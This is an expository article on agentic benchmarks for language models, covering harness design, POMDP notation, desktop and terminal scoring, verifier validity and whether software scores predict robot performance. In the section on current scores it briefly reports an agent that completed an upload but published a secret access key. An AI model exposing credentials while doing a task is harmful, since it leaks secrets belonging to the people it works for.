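# Agentic settings for language models: software environments, robots, and whether evaluation results transfer between them

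## What makes a test of a language model agentic

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text, and nowadays usually pictures too, and produces text. For years researchers tested these models mostly by giving them fixed questions and comparing their answers with a key. In an agentic test, the model acts on an environment, such as a folder of files, a web browser or a robot arm. It sees what each action did, acts again, and is scored at the end on the state in which it has left the environment. A system that works this way is called an agent.

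A software agent acts through code, typed commands, tool calls or a graphical interface. An embodied agent moves a physical or simulated body that has weight, touches things and senses only part of its surroundings. Software tests are much easier to run in bulk than robot tests, so it would be useful to predict from software scores how well a model would control a robot. Whether this works depends on what the two kinds of test have in common, and therefore on the meaning of "agentic", which researchers define differently.

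### One task in three forms

Suppose an office folder contains a spreadsheet of invoices, and somebody wants to know the total for March.

In the simplest version of the test, the tester pastes the contents of the spreadsheet into the prompt (the model's input) and asks for the total. The model may reason at length before it answers, but the prompt contains everything it needs, and its answer affects only its score.

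Now the tester leaves out the file's contents and supplies its name and a description of a function for reading files. The model can't run the function because it only produces text. Instead, it writes a request in an agreed format, and a program outside the model runs the function and returns the file's contents as new input. This process, called tool use, adds an action and makes what the model reads depend on what it did. If it requests the wrong file, it gets the wrong numbers. Reading a file doesn't change the folder.

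Finally, the tester gives the model the goal of correcting the March total in a report to match the invoices and saving the report. The model lists the files in the folder, finds two spreadsheets with almost the same name, opens both, notices that one invoice appears twice, deletes a row, and tries to save, which fails because the report is read-only. Each action affects what the model faces next. If it deletes the wrong row at step five, it will be working from a damaged spreadsheet at step nine, and nobody will tell it. It also has to decide when it has finished. The grader can ignore what the model writes about its work and check the saved report.

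The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic LLM as an LLM plus a harness, the program that keeps the model going between turns. The harness builds each prompt, runs the tools that the model requests, keeps track of state and feeds the results back, with no human in between. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are harnesses for programming. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a short listing of a harness's core loop. The loop gathers what the model should read, calls the model, and stops if the reply contains no tool call. Otherwise it runs the call, appends the result and repeats. This listing is for robots, but coding agents use the same control flow.

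The same task can appear in more than one of these forms. SWE-bench is a collection of real problem reports from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the task is to write a change that fixes the problem. In *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents*, Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe the original set-up, in which testers put the relevant code into the prompt and the model wrote its fix as text. They call such models "semi-agents". Later systems made the test agentic by adding a terminal through which the model could search and edit the files itself, while the problem reports stayed the same.

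### The loop as a decision process

Most of the literature writes this loop down as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a mathematical description of a decision-maker that acts repeatedly on a world it cannot fully see. ("Markov" means that what happens next depends on the present state and the action, and not on how the present state came about.) Papers differ a little in their ingredients. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) contains a fairly full set, which with small changes of notation runs as follows:

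- sₜ is the state at turn t: everything that is true of the environment at that moment. The agent never receives it directly.
- μ is the distribution from which the starting state s₁ comes.
- oₜ is the observation. The environment generates it from the state by a rule Ω, so that oₜ ~ Ω(· | sₜ), where the sign ~ means "drawn at random from".
- hₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ) is the history of everything the agent has seen and done so far.
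- aₜ is the action, which the agent chooses by its policy π: aₜ ~ π(· | hₜ).
- P is the transition rule, which produces the next state from the present one and the action: sₜ₊₁ ~ P(· | sₜ, aₜ).
- T is the maximum number of turns. The episode ends there, or earlier if the agent issues an action that means "stop".
- R is the score, which in this context also goes by the name of reward.

In training, researchers often give a reward at every turn. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng et al., 2025) divides this into a reward for completing the task, smaller rewards for progress along the way, and zero otherwise. It also multiplies later rewards by powers of a discount factor γ below 1, so that an early success counts for more than a late one. A test usually needs only the reward at the end. In the same notation, an exam-style task has the prompt as its only state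 and the entire reply as its only action. T equals 1, so the episode ends before any consequence of the reply can reach the model.

The scheme fits a desktop and a robot equally well. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied it to office and web tasks inside a virtual machine, a complete computer imitated in software. *ROSWORLD* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) took 40 of those tasks and placed a simulated robot in front of the computer to operate it with a keyboard and mouse.

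| Part of the loop | Desktop task of Xie and colleagues | Robot task of Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| State s | Files, open programs and settings in the virtual machine | The same, plus the positions and motions of arm, keys and mouse |
| Observation o | The instruction with a screenshot, a text listing of the items on screen, or both | The instruction, two camera pictures, camera calibration, joint angles, tool position and contact force |
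| Action a | Python code that moves the mouse, clicks or types | One to eight motions or waits, each motion at most 8 cm, the whole reply at most 2 seconds |
| Transition P | The operating system carries out the input | A physics simulator moves the arm, a key registers after 2 mm of travel, and then the operating system reacts |
| End | The action DONE or FAIL, or the step limit | The action "done", or 100 replies |
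| Score R | A script checks the final state and returns a number from 0 to 1 | The same script |

The table does not show that a desktop agent can do more in one step than the robot can. To save a document, a desktop agent can send Ctrl+S in one line of code, while the robot has to move its tool over the right key, press it, and lift off again. One of the two bodies that Ma and colleagues tried, an arm with a single rigid probe, cannot hold one key while pressing another, so it needs another way to save. A limit of 100 turns is therefore much tighter for the robot.

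An agent doesn't always receive the full history hₜ either. The robot's harness passes only the last three rounds to its model. A policy can't use what the harness has dropped, which is one reason to attribute a score to the model and harness together.

### Where the published definitions part company

In October 2025, more than 40 experts took part in a workshop on evaluating agentic AI at the Brookings Institution. Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) report in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* that there is no consensus on what the term covers. Some accounts define an agent by its use of tools, more classical ones require a system to perceive, plan and act, and others add continual learning. Tabassi and colleagues prefer to treat agency as a spectrum rather than enforce a single definition. That seems right for regulators, who care about what a system can do, whatever its label.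 But anyone comparing test results needs a sharper definition, and the published ones differ because they define different things.

*Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent by how it is built. An agent places the model in a multi-step flow, maintains a state that several model calls share, and uses external tools. The survey therefore excludes benchmarks that need only a single model call, such as GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Yet its chart of agent evaluation also lists GSM8K under planning and multi-step reasoning, presumably because GSM8K measures the step-by-step reasoning that agents need, even though it doesn't test the model as an agent.

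*Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues, 2025) defines agentic models by three abilities, which are reasoning, acting and interacting with other agents. Most of the systems it covers concentrate on one of the three. The textbook by van Duijn and colleagues adds a stricter condition, that an agent uses feedback to adapt its policy. Read literally, this would exclude many systems that are commonly called agents. But van Duijn and colleagues evidently apply the condition loosely, because the first of their five agent styles is a plain query to a model.

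Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science*, treat an evaluation as a function E: X → Y, where X is the evidence that the evaluator may look at and Y is the set of possible verdicts. In response-centred evaluation, X is an answer, while in interactive evaluation it includes a trajectory, which is the record of observations, actions and changes of state. A test counts as interactive if the system operates in a loop with something outside it, if what it meets next depends at least partly on what it did before, and if that dependence affects the verdict. Ten questions in a fixed order don't meet these conditions, and neither does a long stretch of private reasoning.

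By that standard, a test given to an agent can still be response-centred. Xuan and colleagues say this happens when the agent's actions don't affect later conditions or when the evaluator judges only the final output. The second condition has to be read with output and state kept distinct, since most of the interactive benchmarks in their survey check little beyond the final state. An output is what the model writes, while a state is what its actions bring about, so checking the final state still evaluates an effect of the interaction.

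The three accounts also differ on robots. Plaat and colleagues count robots among the tools that let a language model act in the world. Yehudai and colleagues mention embodied agents but place them outside their main focus. Xuan and colleagues' criterion does not exclude robots, but the environments they list are web pages, operating systems, phones, applications and games.

A language model can often use a robot through the same interface as any other tool, but much more may happen inside each call. *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026), a study of a simulated mobile robot, gives its agent exactly 11 actions, all of them tools, for moving about, perceiving, handling objects, talking to a user and ending the episode. It models this as a POMDP, with the exact positions of objects in the hidden state. A tool that reads a file returns either the contents or an error. A tool that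 picks up a cup may start a pretrained policy, a separate network that turns camera images into movements, and that network can fail in ways that are never reported to the language model.

The criterion of Xuan and colleagues is the most useful of the three for comparing software with robots, because it leaves open what the environment consists of. Such comparisons call for a slightly narrower definition of an agentic setting, as a test in which the model chooses actions over several steps, sees their effects, and is scored on the resulting state of the environment.

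### A function call, a text adventure and a robot program

Yehudai and colleagues recount that in early tests of function calling, the user's request contained all the necessary values, the model wrote one call, and a program compared the call's structure with a reference without needing to run it. Plaat and colleagues class this as acting, since the model has learned to operate a tool, while Xuan and colleagues class it as response-centred, because the call is simply the answer in another format. A single call that nobody executes is not an agentic setting, however useful the skill, but the same call can be part of one if its result changes what the model has to deal with next. Later benchmarks such as ToolSandbox work this way, with tools that alter a lasting state and a simulated user who replies.

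Text adventures are games in which the player types commands such as "open chest" and reads a description of what happened. They satisfy the loop completely. *A Systematic Survey of Text Worlds as Embodied Natural Language Environments* (2021) models the player as a POMDP and gives examples of the observation rule. The contents of a locked container are reported as "unknown" until the player unlocks it. A player who touches a cup of tea learns only that it is "hot", "warm" or "cool", and needs a thermometer to learn that it is 70 °C. The setting is therefore agentic, but the survey's description of it as embodied is more doubtful. The player has a location and can't reach things in the next room, but there is no contact or motion, and "open chest" never partly succeeds. A model playing a text adventure is better thought of as a software agent in an environment that describes a physical one.

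A program written for a robot is the hardest of these cases. Whether the test is agentic depends on how often the model sees the effect of what it wrote. Suppose a model receives a description of a robot and a task and writes a program, which the robot runs to the end. The robot may make hundreds of movements and adjust many of them to its sensor readings, but this feedback stays inside the program, and the model has acted only once. Zhang and colleagues allow for this in their notation, in which one action may stand for a whole sequence (a₁, …, aₖ) of simpler ones. On that reading T equals 1, and the test is not agentic. If the model instead gets the error messages and camera pictures back, revises the program and tries again, the same robot and task become an agentic setting.

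Software has this ambiguity too. Each action in Xie and colleagues' benchmark is a piece of Python code, so a model can put a loop inside one action and click many times before it looks at the screen again.

### What changes when the agent has a body

*Intelligence Across Embodiments* (2026) defines embodiment as the configuration of sensing, shape, mechanics, actuation and low-level control through which an agent interacts with the world. *Physical AI* (2026) defines it similarly and notes that, as a result, a change anywhere in the system can change what an action means. For example, when told to move its hand five centimetres forward, one robot may shut a drawer while another stops short of it.

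Six properties tend to distinguish embodied tests from tests in software, though none separates them completely: how precisely the agent's actions are carried out, how much it observes, whether it can start over, whether it is under time pressure, whether its effects are permanent, and how easy the result is to score.

A software agent that clicks on a given pixel hits that pixel, but Ma and colleagues found that the robot at the keyboard often misses a press, hits the wrong key, or touches something with another part of its arm. Robots of the same design also differ because of manufacturing tolerances, loads and calibration. Exact execution helps only if the agent chooses the right action, though, and the models that Xie and colleagues tested in 2024 had trouble working out from a screenshot where to click.

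The amount an agent can observe doesn't cleanly separate software settings from robotic ones. Wang and colleagues point out that a coding agent can read the complete state of its project, since source code is already text, whereas a robot gets a stream of images that each show part of the room at one moment. But a desktop agent also has a partial view, because a screenshot shows the windows in front and not the files behind them. With simulated robots, the tester decides how much to reveal. The simulator holds the exact position of every object, and the tester can pass it to the model or withhold it.

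A reset returns the environment to an earlier state so that the agent can try again. Testers can reset a virtual machine at any time by restoring a snapshot, which is a stored copy of the whole computer. In a real kitchen, somebody has to wash the pan and put it back, and it won't end up in exactly the same spot. A simulated kitchen, however, is as easy to restore as a virtual machine, while a live website with other people's orders on it is harder to restore.

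Both software and robot tests can also differ in whether the environment waits while the model thinks. A text editor waits, but a ticket-buying session may expire before a software agent finishes. A rolling ball normally keeps moving, but Ma and colleagues stop the physics while the model deliberates, so their robot faces no time pressure. An episode of 100 steps takes them two to five hours, most of which is the model computing.

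Xie and colleagues use a virtual machine partly because it prevents the agent from doing lasting damage to the host computer. The test set-up therefore makes the agent's mistakes in software easy to undo. Outside it, an agent can send an email or delete the only copy of a database, and these actions are no easier to undo than a robot breaking a glass.

Scoring needs a verifier, a program or person that decides from the final state whether the agent completed the task. An agent also needs something of the kind during the task, to know whether its last step worked. A command on a computer finishes and returns an exit code, a number that signals success or failure. A robot closes its gripper and may be holding the cup, the rim or air. Wang and colleagues work out what a reliable signal is worth. Let a task have n steps, each of which succeeds with probability p. With no checks the task succeeds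 with probability pⁿ. Now let an evaluator judge each attempt, correctly with probability α, and let the agent make up to k attempts at a step, trying again whenever the evaluator reports failure. A new attempt follows either a success that the evaluator misjudges or a failure that it catches, so its probability is

r = p(1 − α) + (1 − p)α

and the chance that the step succeeds and passes within k attempts is

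p\* = pα(1 + r + r² + … + rᵏ⁻¹) = pα(1 − rᵏ) / (1 − r).

With p = 0.85, k = 5 and a task of ten steps, an agent without checks completes the task about 20% of the time. A perfect evaluator raises this to 99.9%, and one that is right 90% of the time raises it to 82%. With an evaluator no better than chance, the rate falls to 14%, which is worse than not checking at all.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that a failed attempt leaves the step available. Wang and colleagues regard it as a lower bound for a well-designed harness, because such a harness diagnoses each failure and changes the next attempt. This is plausible when another attempt is possible. A robot that has knocked the cup off the table may not get one, and then the estimate is too high. How much a good evaluator helps therefore also depends on whether the environment can be reset and whether actions have permanent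 effects.

Wang and colleagues write that software already gives coding agents readable state and clear signals of success or failure, as a result of decades of engineering. But these are not always available. Xie and colleagues had to write 134 different evaluation functions to score 369 desktop tasks, and they had to reverse-engineer how one email program stores account data in order to read it.

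Because the six properties vary separately, the term "robot test" covers very different tests. The simulated robot at the keyboard acts inexactly and sees only part of the scene, as a physical robot would. But testers can restore its desktop, the simulation pauses while the model decides, nothing breaks permanently, and a script scores the result. In those four respects, the test is closer to a desktop test than to a test of a robot in somebody's kitchen. Its results are good evidence of how well a model aims and sees, but little evidence of how well it acts under time pressure or avoids breaking things.

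### Level, ranking and trend

The claim that software results carry over to robots can mean at least three things. Transfer of level means that a model succeeds at similar rates in both settings. Transfer of ranking means that the models that do better in one setting also do better in the other. Transfer of trend means that when a new generation of a model improves on the old one in one setting, it also improves in the other. Here are invented scores for two generations of models from two imaginary developers, Alder and Birch.

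| Model | Software tasks completed | Robot tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Alder 1 | 40% | 20% |
| Alder 2 | 80% | 35% |
| Birch 1 | 50% | 5% |
| Birch 2 | 90% | 15% |

Each developer's newer model beats its older one in both columns, so the trend transfers from software to the robot. The level of performance doesn't transfer, as Birch 2 drops from 90% to 15%. The ranking also changes. Birch 2 is the best model in software but only the third best on the robot, behind Alder 1, which is the worst in software. Of the six pairs of models, three come out in the same order in both columns and three in the opposite order, so the rank correlation is zero. The software column would therefore be a poor guide for a warehouse manager choosing a robot's model, though the past trend supports using it to predict that the next generation will be better at robot tasks.

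Ranking and trend can transfer without level, as they would if every robot score were a third of the software score. If the levels matched exactly, ranking and trend would match too, but if they matched only roughly, two models of similar strength could still rank in the opposite order.

Real scores are also noisy. On a test of 40 tasks, a model with a true success rate of 50% will score at least 10 percentage points above or below that in roughly one run out of four, so small differences in rank mean little. If every model scores zero on a robot test, that is enough to refute transfer of level for models that do well in software, but it gives no information about ranking.

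Trend is the easiest of the three to find and to overrate. Newer models tend to score higher on most tests, whatever the subject. We would expect software and robot scores to rise together if skill in software helped with robots, but also if both rose with the models' general ability.

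## Desktop and terminal tasks: how software agents are scored

Two of the standard tests for software agents are OSWorld, a desktop benchmark by Xie and colleagues, and Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. A score on either depends on what the agent starts with, which actions it may take and what the verifier checks. Changing one of these can move a score by more than the gap between two competing models.

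### An expense claim on a desktop

A typical task in the original OSWorld takes a person about two minutes. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) introduces 108 longer tasks, with a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to submit a travel expense claim through an old-fashioned web portal.

The harness starts the virtual machine from a prepared state. A guideline for claims is already open, and the employee has a mailbox, a bank account and an earlier expense report. The model sees screenshots and responds by clicking and typing. After each action, the harness waits three seconds before sending the next screenshot.

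The agent reads the guideline to find out which account codes to use and which documents to upload. It searches the mailbox for receipts and e-tickets and matches them to charges in the bank account. The form also asks for employee details that aren't in the instruction, so the agent has to find them in the earlier report. While it works, a new email arrives that changes what the claim should contain. The documents also contain an inconsistency that the agent can't resolve by reading, so it should ask the user. A separate language model plays the user and answers only from a fixed set of facts. The agent then reviews and submits the claim.

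The verifier compares the final state of the computer and its web services with a list of checkpoints, on average about 27 per task, and ignores the order in which the agent reached them. Most checks are ordinary code. A language model judges what code can't easily check, such as whether an email suits its occasion, and these judgments make up 11.5% of the total score.

There are two ways to turn checkpoints into a result. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which describes a system for long tasks, calls them binary accuracy, the share of tasks with a perfect score, and partial accuracy, the average score over all tasks. An agent that fills in the whole claim correctly but misses the late email could earn most of the partial credit and still fail under the binary rule.

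### A password in a terminal

Terminal-Bench, by Merrill, Shaw and colleagues (2026), works with text instead of screenshots. Its test runner, Harbor, starts each task in a fresh container, an isolated set of files and programs that behaves much like a separate computer. The model uses a simple harness called Terminus-2 to type commands and read their output until it declares the task finished or runs out of time. Test scripts then check the final state of the container.

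*TerminalWorld* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) ran its own tasks on the same software. In one, the agent has to extract login details from a recording of network traffic. The human whose work inspired the task had used the program ettercap, while agents used tshark and some Python code. Both methods passed because the tests check only the result.

### What the current scores count

Developers usually report scores on OSWorld-Verified, a repaired version of the original OSWorld tasks. According to gentic.news' *Claude Opus 4.8*, the July 2025 repair fixed more than 300 bugs in the 369 tasks, and humans complete 72.4% of the tasks. The best models now score higher. R&D World (2026) compiled a table from the developers' own documents in June 2026 that lists 85.4% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, 85.0% for its Claude Fable 5 and 78.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

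Scores on OSWorld 2.0 started much lower and have risen quickly. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 (Forlini, 2026), and its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives scores for a subset of tasks that needs no internet connection. Vellum, a software company, repeats Anthropic's figures for Claude Fable 5.1.

| Model | Date of report | Version of OSWorld 2.0 | Partial | Binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
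| GPT-5.5 | June 2026 | June release, all 108 tasks | 49.5% | 13.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June 2026 | June release, all 108 tasks | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 September 2026 | August release, offline subset | 65.7% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3 September 2026 | August release, offline subset | 70.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | August release, offline subset | 72.6% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | By September 2026 | August release, with changes by Anthropic | 77.9% | 41.7% |

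The last two rows don't establish that Fable 5.1 is better at using a computer than Astra, because, as OpenAI notes, Anthropic modified both the tasks and the grading. The June and September rows aren't strictly comparable either. The table doesn't include the newer models that both companies released in November, which they describe in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

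Even under a single set of rules, the choice between partial and binary scoring can change the ranking. In the June tests, GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.7 on partial credit (49.5% against 48.9%) but completed fewer tasks (13.0% against 18.2%). The harness also affects results, as Opus 4.7 completed only 13.9% of tasks when it had to send one action at a time instead of several together.

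A success rate of 85% therefore means that a model, run in a particular harness, brought 85% of the listed tasks to a state that the verifier accepts, not that it can do 85% of an office job. XLANG Lab found that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes. An agent can also cause damage that the score doesn't reflect. For example, one agent successfully uploaded a software project but published a secret access key with it.

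### Skipped skills and faulty verifiers

A well-built test can still give a misleading score. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues published in 2025, distinguishes two conditions a benchmark should meet. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the skill the test is meant to measure. Outcome validity means that the verifier reports success if and only if the agent has succeeded.

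Desktop tests have a problem with task validity, because a computer offers many ways to do the same thing. In OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 devoted 78% of its effort to code, programming interfaces and file operations, while Opus 4.7 devoted about 37% to these and 37% to the graphical interface. This is fine for an employer who only wants the work done. But a high score from a model that mostly writes code is weak evidence that it can find a small button in a screenshot and click it, which is the part of desktop work most like controlling a robot. *LongHorizon-Harness* gives the agent a command line as well as a mouse and keyboard, so its OSWorld scores measure yet another mix of skills.

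Outcome validity can fail because a verifier accepts a wrong result or rejects a correct one. In XLANG Lab's example, a task asks for the shortest walking route, and a verifier that checks only the places along the way will accept a driving route. A verifier that is too rigid will reject a correct document over a harmless formatting difference. XLANG Lab had people solve every task, ran several agents on it and looked for both kinds of error, then revised the checks or dropped the task.

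Chu and colleagues automated part of this work. Their tests had to accept the reference solution, fail an agent that did nothing, and reject solutions with some of the steps removed. These checks catch the crudest errors, but a verifier can pass all three and still accept a complete solution that is wrong in a way nobody thought of, or reject a correct one that looks unlike the reference. The commands in successful attempts typically had only 21.4% in common with those in the reference solution, so the verifiers evidently don't require one method, though this doesn't show how many correct solutions they rejected.

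### Tasks from recordings of real work

Chu and colleagues released TerminalWorld in May 2026. They suspected that experts who write test tasks by hand tend to write puzzles, so they looked for tasks that developers actually do and found them on asciinema, a website where people share text recordings of their terminal sessions.

Of the 80,870 recordings, 9,492 remained after removing those that were trivial, exposed private data, used full-screen programs such as text editors, or depended on things that couldn't be reproduced. Claude Sonnet 4.6 inferred each person's goal, wrote an instruction describing the end result but not the steps, and extracted a clean script of the commands. A coding agent then tried to build a container that could run each script and succeeded for 5,035 tasks. The agent wrote tests by comparing the files before and after the script ran. After the three trials, 1,530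 tasks remained.

The process mostly preserved the original purpose. Three of the researchers examined a random sample of 150 tasks and, by majority vote, judged 90.7% faithful to the recording. For the main experiment, the team checked 200 tasks by hand, favoring longer ones. These tasks are more realistic than puzzles but not fully realistic, because Harbor cuts off the network connection and few developers work without one.

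The team tested eight models with Terminus-2. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, completed 62.5% of the 200 tasks, and the weakest, MiniMax M2.7, completed 49.0%. Opus 4.7 was also tested in three other harnesses and scored 58.0% in Claude Code, 52.0% in mini-SWE-agent and 45.0% in OpenHands. Its scores varied more across harnesses than the eight models' scores varied within Terminus-2. Much of the variation across harnesses arose because the other harnesses had to be installed inside each container, and on old versions of Linux the installation often failed before the agent could start. Excluding failed starts, Opus 4.7's four scores range from 57.3% to 64.8%. GPT-5.5 scored 53.5% in Terminus-2 and 48.5% in Codex, or 56.6% and 56.1% excluding failed starts.

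Chu and colleagues conclude that the harness affects cost more than ability. The full run of Opus 4.7 did cost $371 in OpenHands and only $63 in Terminus-2, but a remaining gap of seven points would be enough to reorder most of the eight models.

### How much a correlation of 0.20 can bear

Chu and colleagues compared each developer's official Terminal-Bench 2.0 score with their own. This comparison is their most important result for questions of transfer.

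| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Harness and reasoning effort there | TerminalWorld, all in Terminus-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.7% | Codex, extra high | 53.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.4% | Terminus-2, maximum | 62.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.5% | Terminus-2, high | 55.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67.9% | Developer's own, maximum | 50.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 66.7% | Terminus-2, default | 57.5% |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 65.4% | Terminus-2, default | 54.0% |
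| GLM 5.1 | 63.5% | Terminus-2, default | 57.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 57.0% | Claude Code, default | 49.0% |

The Pearson correlation is 0.20, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means the points lie on a rising straight line. Of the 28 pairs of models, 17 rank in the same order on both benchmarks, compared with the 14 expected by chance. Chu and colleagues take this as a sign that the two benchmarks measure different abilities.

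They may be right, but eight models are too few to establish it. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, which includes both a strong positive relation and a fairly strong negative one. Removing a single model can also change the correlation a great deal. It rises to 0.57 without GPT-5.5 and falls to −0.18 without MiniMax M2.7.

GPT-5.5 also had the largest difference in settings between the two tests. It ran in Codex with extra-high reasoning effort on Terminal-Bench, but in Terminus-2 with medium effort on TerminalWorld. The harness probably isn't the explanation, since GPT-5.5 did no better on TerminalWorld in Codex, but the difference in effort could be. For the five models that used Terminus-2 on both tests, the correlation is 0.49, though this is an even smaller sample.

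Noise is a further problem because the scores are close together, with six of the eight models between 50% and 57.5% on TerminalWorld. If the 200 tasks were independent draws, a model with a true success rate of 55% would have a standard error of √(0.55 × 0.45 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The standard deviation of the eight scores is only 4.3 points, so up to 3.5² / 4.3², or about two-thirds, of the variance between models could be noise. With that much noise, even a perfect underlying relation would appear as a correlation of about √(1 − 0.66) ≈ 0.58. The real share of noise is probably smaller, because all the models faced the same tasks.

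Chu and colleagues' second argument is that in 55.3% of failed attempts the agent never used a specialised tool that appears in the reference solution. One agent spent 56 turns building a document file by hand when the right program was already installed. But successful agents also tended to use different commands from the reference, so the 55.3% figure alone is not enough to conclude that ignorance of tools caused the failures.

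### Two software tests as a yardstick

Correlations between scores on other software tests vary widely. OpenAI lists the scores of six models on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and two other coding tests, FrontierCode 1.1 Extended and DeepSWE. Terminal-Bench scores have a correlation of 0.91 with FrontierCode scores and −0.31 with DeepSWE scores. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a small model from Google, accounts for much of the difference. It ranks last on Terminal-Bench, with 19.1%, and last on FrontierCode, but second on DeepSWE, where all six models score within seven points of each other.

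No single figure describes how well software results transfer to other software, and 0.20 is not an upper limit. But a correlation of, say, 0.5 between a software test and a robot test would not by itself show that results transfer poorly because robots have bodies, since two software tests can correlate less than that. A lower success rate on the robot test would not show it either, because success rates also fall between software tests. All eight models scored between 6.5 and 29 points lower on TerminalWorld than on Terminal-Bench, and Claude Opus 4.8 fell from about 83% on OSWorld-Verified to 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0, though both are desktop tests.

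To find out how a robot's body affects the results, researchers need to test the same models at the same reasoning effort in similar harnesses, and the models need to differ enough in ability for a ranking to be meaningful. It helps most to keep the same tasks and verifier too, as Ma and colleagues did when they gave OSWorld tasks to a robot at a keyboard.

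## Household tasks in text and in simulated rooms

Researchers were giving agents the same household chores in text and in simulated surroundings years before Ma and colleagues put a robot at a keyboard. A request such as "put a clean apple in the fridge" takes several steps but no specialist knowledge, and a program can check the state of the kitchen afterward.

By 2020, two kinds of simulator were available for household tasks. TextWorld is an engine for making text adventures. ALFRED is a collection of chores set in a simulator called THOR, where the agent sees pictures of furnished rooms and moves through them in small steps.

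### The same chores in words and in pictures

For *ALFWorld*, Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020) wrote a formal description of each ALFRED scene and generated a matching text adventure from it, so every chore existed both in text and in a simulated room.

In the text version of a chore such as putting a hot potato on the countertop, the agent reads a list of the furniture, types a command to go to the fridge, reads what is there, takes the potato, and types another command to heat it in the microwave. In the visual version, "go to" and "heat" each become a series of smaller actions, such as moving ahead, turning, looking down, opening a door, and switching something on.

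Shridhar and colleagues trained an agent called BUTLER in the text version to imitate a rule-based expert. BUTLER was a small network built for this purpose, much weaker than today's language models. They then moved it to the visual version without further training, adding an object detector to turn each picture into the kind of sentence BUTLER knew and a controller to turn each of its commands into movements. This was an early direct test of whether skill in text carries over to a simulated body.

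| Setting, all six types of chore | Familiar rooms | Unfamiliar rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Text version | 40% | 35% |
| Visual version, with perfect object recognition and instant travel | 37% | 26% |
| Visual version, with the real detector and controller | 19% | 10% |

When the agent moved from text to simulated rooms, its success fell by half in familiar rooms and by more than two-thirds in unfamiliar ones. Most of this loss came from errors in recognition and travel. When both were perfect (middle row), the agent recovered 18 of the 21 points it had lost in familiar rooms and 16 of the 25 in unfamiliar ones. Some of the rest comes from facts that the text version leaves out, such as object size, so TextWorld lets an agent put a large pot into a small microwave. The text scores are also slightly inflated, because Shridhar and colleagues trained each agent eight times and kept the run that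 did best on the text test.

Training in text was still useful. In a separate experiment, again with perfect recognition and travel, agents trained only in text completed 34.3% of chores in unfamiliar rooms, while agents trained for the same number of episodes in the visual version completed 23.1%. In familiar rooms, the visually trained agents completed more chores than the text-trained agents (33.6% versus 27.1%), which suggests that they had partly memorised the rooms.

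Planning was most of what transferred, because BUTLER never chose its own movements. When it issued "go to fridge", the controller looked up the fridge and a good place to stand on a ready-made map of the room, and a route planner computed the shortest path. To pick something up, the controller passed the object's outline to the simulator, which completed the action. The agent itself decided only what to do next, such as searching one drawer after another for a knife. The experiment is good evidence that such habits carry over from text to pictures, but it didn't test whether a text-trained agent can steer a body or grip a cup.

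### Chores as one software test among others

*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) included the existing text version of ALFWorld among eight environments for testing 27 large language models. It classed ALFWorld as a game, in a suite that also covered databases, an operating system and web shopping. GPT-4 completed 78% of the 50 chores, the next-best model 58%, and no open model more than 12%. In all, 64% of attempts ended because the model issued a command that was not on the permitted list. The score therefore depended heavily on following instructions, as it would in any software test.

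The text version is still in use. *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) tells its model that it is a home robot and gives it ten skills, including "heat" and "clean", but the model receives and sends only text, so it is a software agent.

*VisualAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) combines 181 household chores in the OmniGibson simulator with tasks in Minecraft, phone apps, websites and web design. The model receives images of the rooms, but its actions are still high-level commands such as "grasp" and "put inside". GPT-4o completed 41.4% of the chores but only 18.2% of the web tasks, so chores in a simulated house are not necessarily harder for a model than tasks on a screen.

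The table gives rank correlations, calculated from both suites' published scores, to show whether the models that did best at chores also did best at software tasks. For VisualAgentBench, it covers only the nine commercial models because the open ones had extra training on the tasks.

| Chores compared with | All models | Stronger models only |
|---|---|---|
| Databases (AgentBench) | 0.85 (27 models) | 0.26 (8 commercial models) |
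| Web shopping (AgentBench) | 0.71 (27 models) | −0.25 (8 commercial models) |
| Phone apps (VisualAgentBench) | 0.90 (9 models) | 0.77 (top 7 overall) |
| Websites (VisualAgentBench) | 0.56 (9 models) | 0.05 (top 7 overall) |

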